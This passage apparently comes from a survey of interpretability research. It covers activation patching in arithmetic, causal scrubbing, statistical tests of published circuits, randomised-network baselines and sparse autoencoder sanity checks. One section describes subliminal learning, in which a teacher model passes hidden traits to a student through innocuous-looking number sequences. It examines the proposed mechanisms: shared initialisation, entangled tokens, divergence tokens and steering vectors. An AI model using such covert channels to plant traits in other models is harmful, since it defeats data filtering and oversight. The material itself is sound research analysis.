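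Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's activations from the question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the sum from the months question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never named a month. Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, and transfers in this direction worked about as often as the model normally gets these questions right. For a researcher who had given this pattern a probability of 0.7 if the model adds and 0.02 if it turns the circle, the result would multiply the odds in favor of adding by 35.

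They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Each group of these neurons computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The same neurons are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which is evidence against a separate set of rules for each kind of question. The result also supports the trigonometric account in Llama3.1-8B, where it had looked weakest because Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that the helix for a + b mattered less there than in their other models.

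Whether the model follows an algorithm or a bag of heuristics is still open. A neuron that helps compute a sum's last digit fits either description. The 28 neurons also perform only addition, while Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations served that operation alone. The model most likely has a shared mechanism for adding, built from neurons with simple patterns, alongside more specialised neurons. Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as an algorithm, which no experiment can settle.

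### Subliminal learning: hidden meaning or a shared start

When a student model picks up a preference for cats from its teacher's number sequences, one possible explanation is that the numbers have meanings related to cats. A teacher with this preference might write 9 unusually often because cats are supposed to have nine lives, and the student might pick up the preference from that association.

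The experiment's filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, which excludes words about cats but not a code in the numbers themselves. A better control is to use a student that is a different model from the teacher. If the numbers carried a meaning, any capable model should be able to pick it up, but if the effect depends on something the teacher and student share, it should weaken when they are different models. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) reports that compatibility between teacher and student had strong effects in the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

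An experiment with images goes further by using data with no meaning. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which a small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of noise. The student's digit outputs receive no training, yet it learns to recognise digits.

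Two explanations remain. The spare outputs might leak information about digits, or the shared starting weights might make the student's training move it toward the teacher. Giving the student different starting weights would distinguish between these explanations, because the teacher's outputs would still carry the same information. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, as its title suggests, favours the shared-weights explanation.

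A theorem by Cloud and colleagues shows why a shared start could have this effect. Suppose both models begin with weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. Its weights become θ₀ − εg, where g is the direction in which the error on the trait rises fastest and ε is the size of the step. The student then takes one step, of size η, towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the table of how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about −εJg, so the student's weights change by

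Δθ ≈ −ηεJᵀJg.

The student's error on the trait therefore changes by about

g · Δθ ≈ −ηε|Jg|²,

which is never positive. To a first approximation, copying the teacher on any inputs moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. The inputs affect only J, so they can be noise. But the argument needs the same J and g for both models. A student with other starting weights has its own, and copying the teacher could move it either way.

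The theorem covers less than the experiments. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a single step from the shared weights and does not guarantee that the student will keep moving towards the trait over many steps. From experiments on handwritten digits, the paper concludes that the alignment does last and helps to produce the effect. The theorem also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait by training. In the cat experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so the theorem does not explain why a prompt acts like a change in the weights. The steering-vector account tries to explain this.

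A shared start may not be necessary, either. Velmurugan cites work by Brockers and colleagues in which models with different hidden layers, or even different architectures, remained compatible as long as the parts that produce their outputs were aligned.

### Which numbers carry the trait

Even with hidden meaning ruled out, we still need to explain how a list of numbers can change a model's preference for animals. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A language model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand internal values, so it can't adjust each probability independently. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher that loves owls will write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same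 will also become more likely to say "owl".

This account predicts that putting the number in a prompt should work without any training, and Zur and colleagues tested that. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the teacher's data.

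*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes results from Schrodi and colleagues, who proposed that the trait is transmitted through divergence tokens. These are the few places in a sequence where the teacher and a model without the trait make different predictions. For example, after "412, 5" an ordinary model might predict a 3 and the cat-loving teacher a 7.

The accounts predict different results if the teacher always writes its most probable token. Zur and colleagues suggested that the signal comes largely from improbable numbers, which the teacher occasionally writes across about 30,000 examples. Without those numbers, this signal disappears and the trait should not transfer. The trait can still transfer on the divergence-token account, because it changes the teacher's most probable token in a few places.

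*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports this test. A love of cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most probable token. This is consistent with the divergence-token account, but the leak of improbable numbers can't explain it. A love of eagles transferred better when the teacher chose more randomly, so improbable numbers may still help with some traits. This agrees with an earlier result from Zur and colleagues. When they stopped GPT-4.1 nano from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

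Schrodi and colleagues also tested their account directly by leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's training. The effect disappeared, even though the student still trained on the rest of the sequences. According to Velmurugan's summary, they concluded that the effect requires neither entanglement across the whole vocabulary nor the leak of improbable tokens.

But this result shows only where the signal is, not why a 7 in place of a 3 should make a student like cats. Entanglement could still be part of the answer. A sharper test would leave out only the divergence tokens where the teacher's number is entangled with the animal. If entanglement matters, this should remove much more of the effect than leaving out the same number of other divergence tokens.

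Some later evidence favours a link through the vocabulary. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Pythia-410M in which students copied a teacher's probabilities for every token except the one that named the trait. The trait still transferred. Tokens with output vectors similar to the missing token's tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.44. Because these students learned from the teacher's probabilities, including those of improbable tokens, the experiment shows that this route can carry a trait, but not that it does so when students learn only from the numbers.

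Velmurugan also found that "entangled" can mean several things. Two tokens may rise and fall together in the model's outputs, or have similar output vectors, but neither shows that one causes the other. Vector similarity predicted the effect of number prompts less well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 8-billion-parameter version (a correlation of 0.11, down from 0.19). In two small Qwen models that split numbers into digits, one scoring method produced a positive association that came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers and disappeared among numbers of the same length. Tokenisation and scoring caused this association, which is a reason to keep both on the list of rival explanations even when the proposed mechanism looks interesting.

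### One direction, many pairs, or the prompt

Entanglement resembles the explanation by many small rules, because each animal has its own numbers. The steering-vector account is instead a single general mechanism, in which the student learns the teacher's steering vector. The two accounts give different reasons why some animals fail to transfer. Zur and colleagues suggested that dogs and lions fail because no number is strongly entangled with them, so the data contain little signal. If the steering-vector account is right, the student may have learned the vector well, but the vector may be bad at producing the trait.

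Looking inside the students whose preferences did not change separates these explanations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, researchers trained students on text from teachers with a vector added to their activations. The students always learned the vector, even when the trait did not appear, and the trait transferred better in cases where adding the vector directly was more effective. These results favour the general mechanism, though the teachers in these experiments had a vector by design. The account is still developing. To explain why students usually need tens of thousands of examples, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) suggests that an error too small to notice in a single training step can dominate the final result.

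Neither entanglement nor a learned vector obviously predicts how much the effect depends on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, an untrained Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training with Qwen's standard system prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the best student named them 50.4% of the time under the same prompt, but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. For cats and eagles, activating the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect, while activating it everywhere except that word produced very little.

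So the student has learned to favour wolves in a particular context rather than in general, which a researcher who tested it only under the training prompt would have missed. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA add-on, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The shared-start theorem doesn't predict that the effect would vanish, since a fully trained student begins from the same weights too. But Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and the company does not disclose how its customers' training runs work. Only OpenAI could test whether the LoRA explanation covers those models, by repeating the runs with and without an add-on.

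## Testing an explanation by intervention and against randomised networks

Researchers can test an explanation of how a network produces a regularity by changing the parts of the network it describes and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They can also repeat the analysis behind the explanation on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism, to see whether the analysis still appears to detect it.

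### Probes, ablation and patching

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a task in which a model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The model should give more probability to endings above 73 than to lower ones, and the small language model GPT-2 does. Suppose a researcher thinks that one attention head carries the start year to the end of the sentence.

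The researcher trains a probe on the head's activations for many such sentences, each labelled with its start year, then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. High accuracy shows that information about the start year is present in the head, but not that later layers use it, or even that training put it there. The token "73" is part of the input, and traces of it can remain after many layers that do nothing useful with it.

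Ablation requires a part to remove, a value to put in its place, and a score for the task. If the model stops favouring later years when the researcher sets an attention head's output to zero, the head matters for the task. But the result doesn't show whether the head carries the year or only signals that the next word should be a number. The score can also fall because the head never produces zero in normal use, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training.

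Activation patching avoids unnatural values by taking the replacement from a second input. Shi and colleagues change 1973 to 1901, which keeps the topic and grammar but removes the need for an ending above 73. The researcher copies the head's activation from the 1901 sentence into a run on the 1973 sentence. If the model now gives substantial probability to endings such as 45, the head carries something that distinguishes the two years. That could be the exact number, the decade or only that the number is high, and finding out which would require testing other pairs, such as 1973 and 1974. Patching also can't reveal information that is the same in both sentences, such as that the event is a war.

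### Testing a whole hypothesis

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test an entire explanation at once. The researcher first states which parts matter and which property of the input each part carries, then replaces every activation that the explanation implies is replaceable. If the head carries only the last two digits of the start year, its activation from "The siege lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" should work equally well. Parts that the explanation leaves out can take their activations from any sentence. The researcher then measures how much of the model's performance remains after all these replacements.

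A low score is strong evidence that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A high score is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many replacements the explanation allowed. An explanation in which every part carries every detail of the input allows no replacements, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Errors can also cancel out, when one bad replacement raises the probability of the right answer and another lowers it.

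Causal scrubbing mostly checks that the output stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention checks for a specific change. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the candidate explanation is that it adds the first two and stores their sum in certain activations. The researcher runs the network on 5 + 6 + 7, copies those activations into a run on 2 + 3 + 4, and checks whether the answer changes from 9 to 15, the sum of 5, 6 and 4.

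| What the copied activations carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| Only the first number | 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 15 |
| The final answer | 18 |

An answer of 15 is good evidence for the explanation because rival explanations predict other numbers. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues used the same logic when they copied activations between questions about months and ordinary sums.

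*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that incompatible explanations can both score highly on the same network, so high accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that works. If a method can search through complicated combinations of activations for one to represent the sum, it may find one that gives the right answers even though the network never computes the sum. The paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

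### When other parts compensate

Ablating a part of a network can have little effect even if the part is important to the intact network. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. They called this the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might train the network to compensate for their loss.

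Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the final score by only 0.5 because later parts of the network make up the other 1.5. A researcher who looked only at the final score would underestimate the head's normal contribution by three quarters.

Two parts may also do the same job all along. If an output switches on whenever either of two signals is on, and both signals copy the same input, removing one copy doesn't change the output. A researcher who removed each copy separately would conclude that neither matters.

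Some later studies have removed parts in groups, as Nikankin and colleagues did with the neurons for several arithmetic rules. Researchers can also compare a part's direct contribution with the effect of removing it, since a large gap suggests that other parts compensated. But they can't test every group of parts. A network with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so they still need a hypothesis about which parts compensate for each other.

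### Patching a direction the network doesn't use

Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activations because they think it represents a single property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that such patching can produce an effect through a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but plays no part in the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

Let a and b be a layer's activations on two inputs. Patching b along a direction v of length 1 replaces it with

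b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Suppose the inputs differ by Δ along a direction d, which later layers ignore. Suppose too that later layers respond to a perpendicular direction r, but that a and b have the same value along r. Patching along d has no effect on the output, and patching along r changes nothing at all. But patching along the direction halfway between them, v = (d + r)/√2, adds

(Δ/√2)v = (Δ/2)(d + r)

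to the activation. This moves it by Δ/2 along r, so the output changes. The patch has taken information from a direction where it had no effect and written it into one where it does. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output can easily find a mixture like this.

One check is to patch the whole layer, replacing b with a. In this example, that leaves the value along r unchanged, so the effect disappears. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway. Another check is to remove from v the component that doesn't affect later layers, and patch along what remains.

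In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The two groups disagree about how often real searches find such directions and whether finding one makes an explanation false, but the arithmetic above is correct either way.

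Neither problem is fully solved, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists both among the reasons that causal methods mislead. But a single successful patch now looks like weak evidence compared with the better recent experiments. For example, Feucht and colleagues made transfers in both directions and predicted a separate answer for each one. A patch that happened to activate a dormant pathway would be unlikely to produce the right number in so many cases.

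### How published circuits did

Shi and colleagues turned these ideas into statistical tests of whole circuits. They treat a model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, joined by edges that carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of these edges. To run a circuit on its own, they keep its edges and supply every other edge with activations from an altered input, such as the sentence about 1901.

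They applied three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The test allows a deviation of ten percentage points, so the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** After the researchers remove the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Every edge in the circuit should matter. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those. Removing a real edge should have a larger effect than removing at least 90% of the random ones.

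They tested six circuits. Two came from models whose weights a compiler had written from a short program, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One of these continues repeated text (induction), another predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring, and a third performs Greater-Than, the task about years. The fourth performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

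| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful control because their correct explanations are known, and a good test should accept them. The induction and docstring circuits came from very small models. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, which is also tiny by current standards.

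A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be useful, because the test measures only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail. In a less strict test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The Greater-Than and indirect-object circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These two circuits clearly include important parts, but they also include unnecessary ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, without making them less faithful.

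Passing the strict tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, and a circuit passes unless the data reject it. With too little data, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

They also found that, for Greater-Than and indirect object identification, replacing activations throughout the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacements came from altered sentences, but not when they were zeros. The result should make researchers cautious about removal tests, because changing the ablation method could change their conclusion about the same circuit.

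### Using randomised networks as a comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. A researcher runs the full analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism and checks whether the analysis still returns an explanation.

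The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, and a simple probe trained on the activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. Neither result could reflect learned information about sentiment, because the model had not been trained.

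A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations because they are weak. It would not remove a large effect that arises because a random network preserves information from its input. For example, the words "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations when the weights are random, so a probe can learn to tell the two words apart.

The paper therefore recommends a test against many randomised networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, measures the strength of each result in the same way, and computes

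p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a result at least as strong) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks (ignoring ties). The 1 added to the numerator counts the trained network itself. With B = 20, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if the trained network beats all 20. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

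Twenty randomised networks are enough for only one test. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of the standard BERT and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below about 0.0042 for each layer, which requires at least 239 randomised networks. Running that many is practical for a probe on a small model, but much less so for a method that takes hours per network.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with B = 100 each time:

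- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing on 1,000 sentences. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on all layers of BERT again seemed to find a lot of information about whether each word was a noun, a verb and so on. Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks, by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing.
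- **Places.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small language model. The embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the last layers the difference from the randomised networks was clear.

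The sentiment result shows that this probe, on these sentences, can do about as well by using individual words. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A fairer test of what the later layers learned would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, such as "not nearly as awful as I expected". The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech and suggests comparing the results with those for a property that a probe can't read off the individual tokens.

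### Which comparison answers which question

Randomising all the weights is only one way to make a comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, and the right choice depends on the claim being tested.

| What the researcher changes | Question that the comparison helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Was the information already present in the embeddings? |
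| The weights of one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The activations, by a random rotation | Does the result depend on these particular neurons or directions? |
| The stage of training, by using an earlier copy | Did the result appear before the network had finished learning? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Could the method find an equally strong result for meaningless labels? |

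A badly chosen comparison can be useless. Rotating the activations doesn't change what an ordinary linear probe can predict, because the probe can learn rotated weights that give the same predictions. The same rotation is a good test of whether individual neurons have meanings, because it mixes the neurons together.

A comparison with a randomised network can also be too weak a test. Trained weights are often much larger or smaller than the random weights a network starts with, and this alone could change the strength of a result. Scaling the random weights to match the size of the trained ones removes this difference.

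Testing against fully randomised networks limits the rate of false positives but doesn't eliminate them, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain is too strong. A researcher who tested many random networks at a threshold of 0.05 could still find something in up to 5% of them. A small p-value shows only that randomised networks rarely produce such a strong result. It doesn't show that the proposed mechanism explains the result, because a trained network differs from a random one in many other ways.

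These comparisons often take little work because they don't require retraining the network. Those that use a rotation or shuffled labels can often reuse saved activations. The paper exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as the researcher runs the comparison before presenting a hypothesis as a finding.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

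In the best-known recent test of this kind, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on versions of the same models with random weights. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some of the random versions were the models before training, and others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The paper is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

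They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description, such as "words about deadlines". It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones on which the feature was active. If its judgements were accurate, the feature counted as interpretable.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only for a control in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared. If a token always has the same embedding, an autoencoder can find features that respond to that token, even if all the later weights are random.

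Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded to one token or to many, and here the trained and randomised models differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The description "active on the word 'span'" can therefore be accurate and earn a high score without describing anything the network learned.

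This finding shows that an average interpretability score can't establish that a sparse autoencoder's features come from learned computation. It doesn't show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that. According to a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the automated scoring. That seems right, since the scoring rewards features that are easy to describe, and features that respond to a single token are the easiest. But other researchers have used similar scores as evidence that their features are meaningful, so this objection supports the warning against relying on such scores.

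Heap and colleagues cite earlier work, from 2023, in which the scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. They also found a larger gap in their own smallest models, so the comparison seems to become less informative as models grow. In a study of chess models that they cite, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest language may be different because many of its concepts correspond to rare words, which random layers preserve. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single move in the input.

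### Randomising the method instead of the network

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with autoencoders trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the directions of the active features together to reconstruct the activation. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed during training, and in another, the encoder's weights were. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder's directions started at random and could move only a limited distance.

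According to the abstract, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, averaging 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single feature that predicts a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. To test editing, the researchers might try to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

But most of the close matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows them to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction at this limit can be written as

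0.8 × (random starting direction) + 0.6 × (learned direction).

It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever direction training favours, so the soft-frozen autoencoder can still learn a lot. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. In one comparison, a trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen version 79%, but the version with a frozen decoder explained only 58% and the one with a frozen encoder 60%. On editing facts, fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, while those with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. Learning therefore improves these scores, although autoencoders with random parts still reach a surprisingly large share of them.

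The test that looks for one predictive feature was the worst measure of learning. At one setting, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 on it, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Scanning 100 words for the one whose frequency rose most has the same problem.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which features the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not as a verdict on the autoencoders.

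Researchers can also test the benchmarks when they know the right answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes autoencoders with random weights, one with shuffled directions, and a perfect one built from the true features. A benchmark that can't rank the perfect autoencoder above the random and shuffled ones can't help researchers choose between real ones.

A simpler check is to run the method again with a different random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports this test for autoencoders of about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared under both seeds. A feature that appears under only one seed may still describe something real in the network, but a researcher who bases an explanation on it should expect another researcher using the same method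 and data to reach a different one.

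## Choosing between explanations that all pass

Two explanations can both pass the comparison with randomised networks and predict the results of interventions equally well. The researcher then needs to know whether more data could distinguish them, whether that would take a new kind of experiment, or whether nothing can.

### Identifiability

Identifiability is whether the available evidence can single out one explanation among those allowed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise by treating every attempt to explain a network as a task with three parts:

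- A set of questions about the network, weighted by importance. A question might be what the network outputs on some input, or what it would output if a researcher forced one activation to a certain value.
- A class of allowed explanations, such as every circuit in the network or every linear probe.
- A measure of error, D, which compares the explanation's answer to a question with the network's.

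The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation e has the lowest total error L(e), apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. When the questions are swaps of activations and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

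The framework distinguishes four ways to go wrong.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation appears by chance because the researcher tested many layers | More data, and a correction for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | The researcher allows only the Clock, and the network uses the Pizza | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different questions, or a narrower class of explanations |
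| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds a property, and the researcher reports that the network uses it | Measuring what the claim is about, and comparing with suitable null models |

Non-identifiability is the hardest of these to notice, because every explanation looks good. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because if two explanations have equal errors, the researcher only measures those errors more precisely.

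### Too little evidence, or too many mechanisms

Several explanations can pass the same tests for two reasons. One is underspecification, where the class of explanations is so flexible that several of its members fit the evidence equally well. This mostly affects probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods that fit a model to activations. The other is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Overdetermination mostly affects ablation and the search for circuits.

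Researchers can address underspecification by allowing fewer explanations, for example by limiting how complicated a probe can be. Overdetermination calls for further tests, usually through more targeted interventions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny case of overdetermination, the output that switches on whenever either of two copies of the same input is on. Call the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the copies A and B. A candidate circuit keeps some of these parts and fixes the rest at 0. If X is 1 half of the time, the candidates give the wrong output this often:

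| Circuit | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without interventions, three circuits tie at zero error. Forcing one part at a time breaks the tie. When the researcher forces A to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit that keeps only B still outputs X. Only the circuit with both parts matches the network under both interventions.

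Dropping a question never helps in a case like this, because it can only let more explanations reach zero error. Researchers can make any task identifiable by allowing only the explanation they prefer. The framework doesn't prevent this, but it requires them to report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption. The tiny case is easy because its wiring is known, but in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations.

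### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

In their first search, they started with circuits and then looked for algorithms that could explain them. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

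They then searched from algorithms to circuits, taking two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They accepted a placement of those values in neurons only if every interchange intervention gave the predicted output. Both formulas had placements that passed, 159 in total.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which they found no explanations. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute more gates at once, up to about four, lowered the number of explanations, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

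These counts overstate the disagreement, because many of the explanations are nearly the same. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of one circuit. Two of them differ only at a single neuron, which receives signals P and Q from earlier neurons. P means that the two inputs are not both 1, and Q means that neither is. The neuron computes "P or Q" in one reading and "P" in the other. Since P is true whenever Q is, the two readings agree on every ordinary input. A researcher could force Q on and P off, but might reasonably not care about a state that the network never enters.

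Two of the four formulas that passed in that network are even more alike. They use the same neurons to draw the same distinctions, and differ only in which side of each distinction has the value 1.

Other differences between explanations matter more, such as which neuron they name. In that same network, either of two neurons could hold the step "at least one input is 1". If an explanation names only one, anyone who tried to change the network's behaviour by editing that neuron would also need to know about the other.

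It is unclear how far this extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why. That is fair, though a researcher has less to prove if their explanation has survived interventions chosen to distinguish it from a specific rival explanation.

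### When the map does the work

A researcher who runs an interchange intervention has to specify which activations hold the variable. If the variable is spread across many neurons, the researcher trains an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, then swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, doesn't require it to be linear.

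Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
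- The network solves the task.

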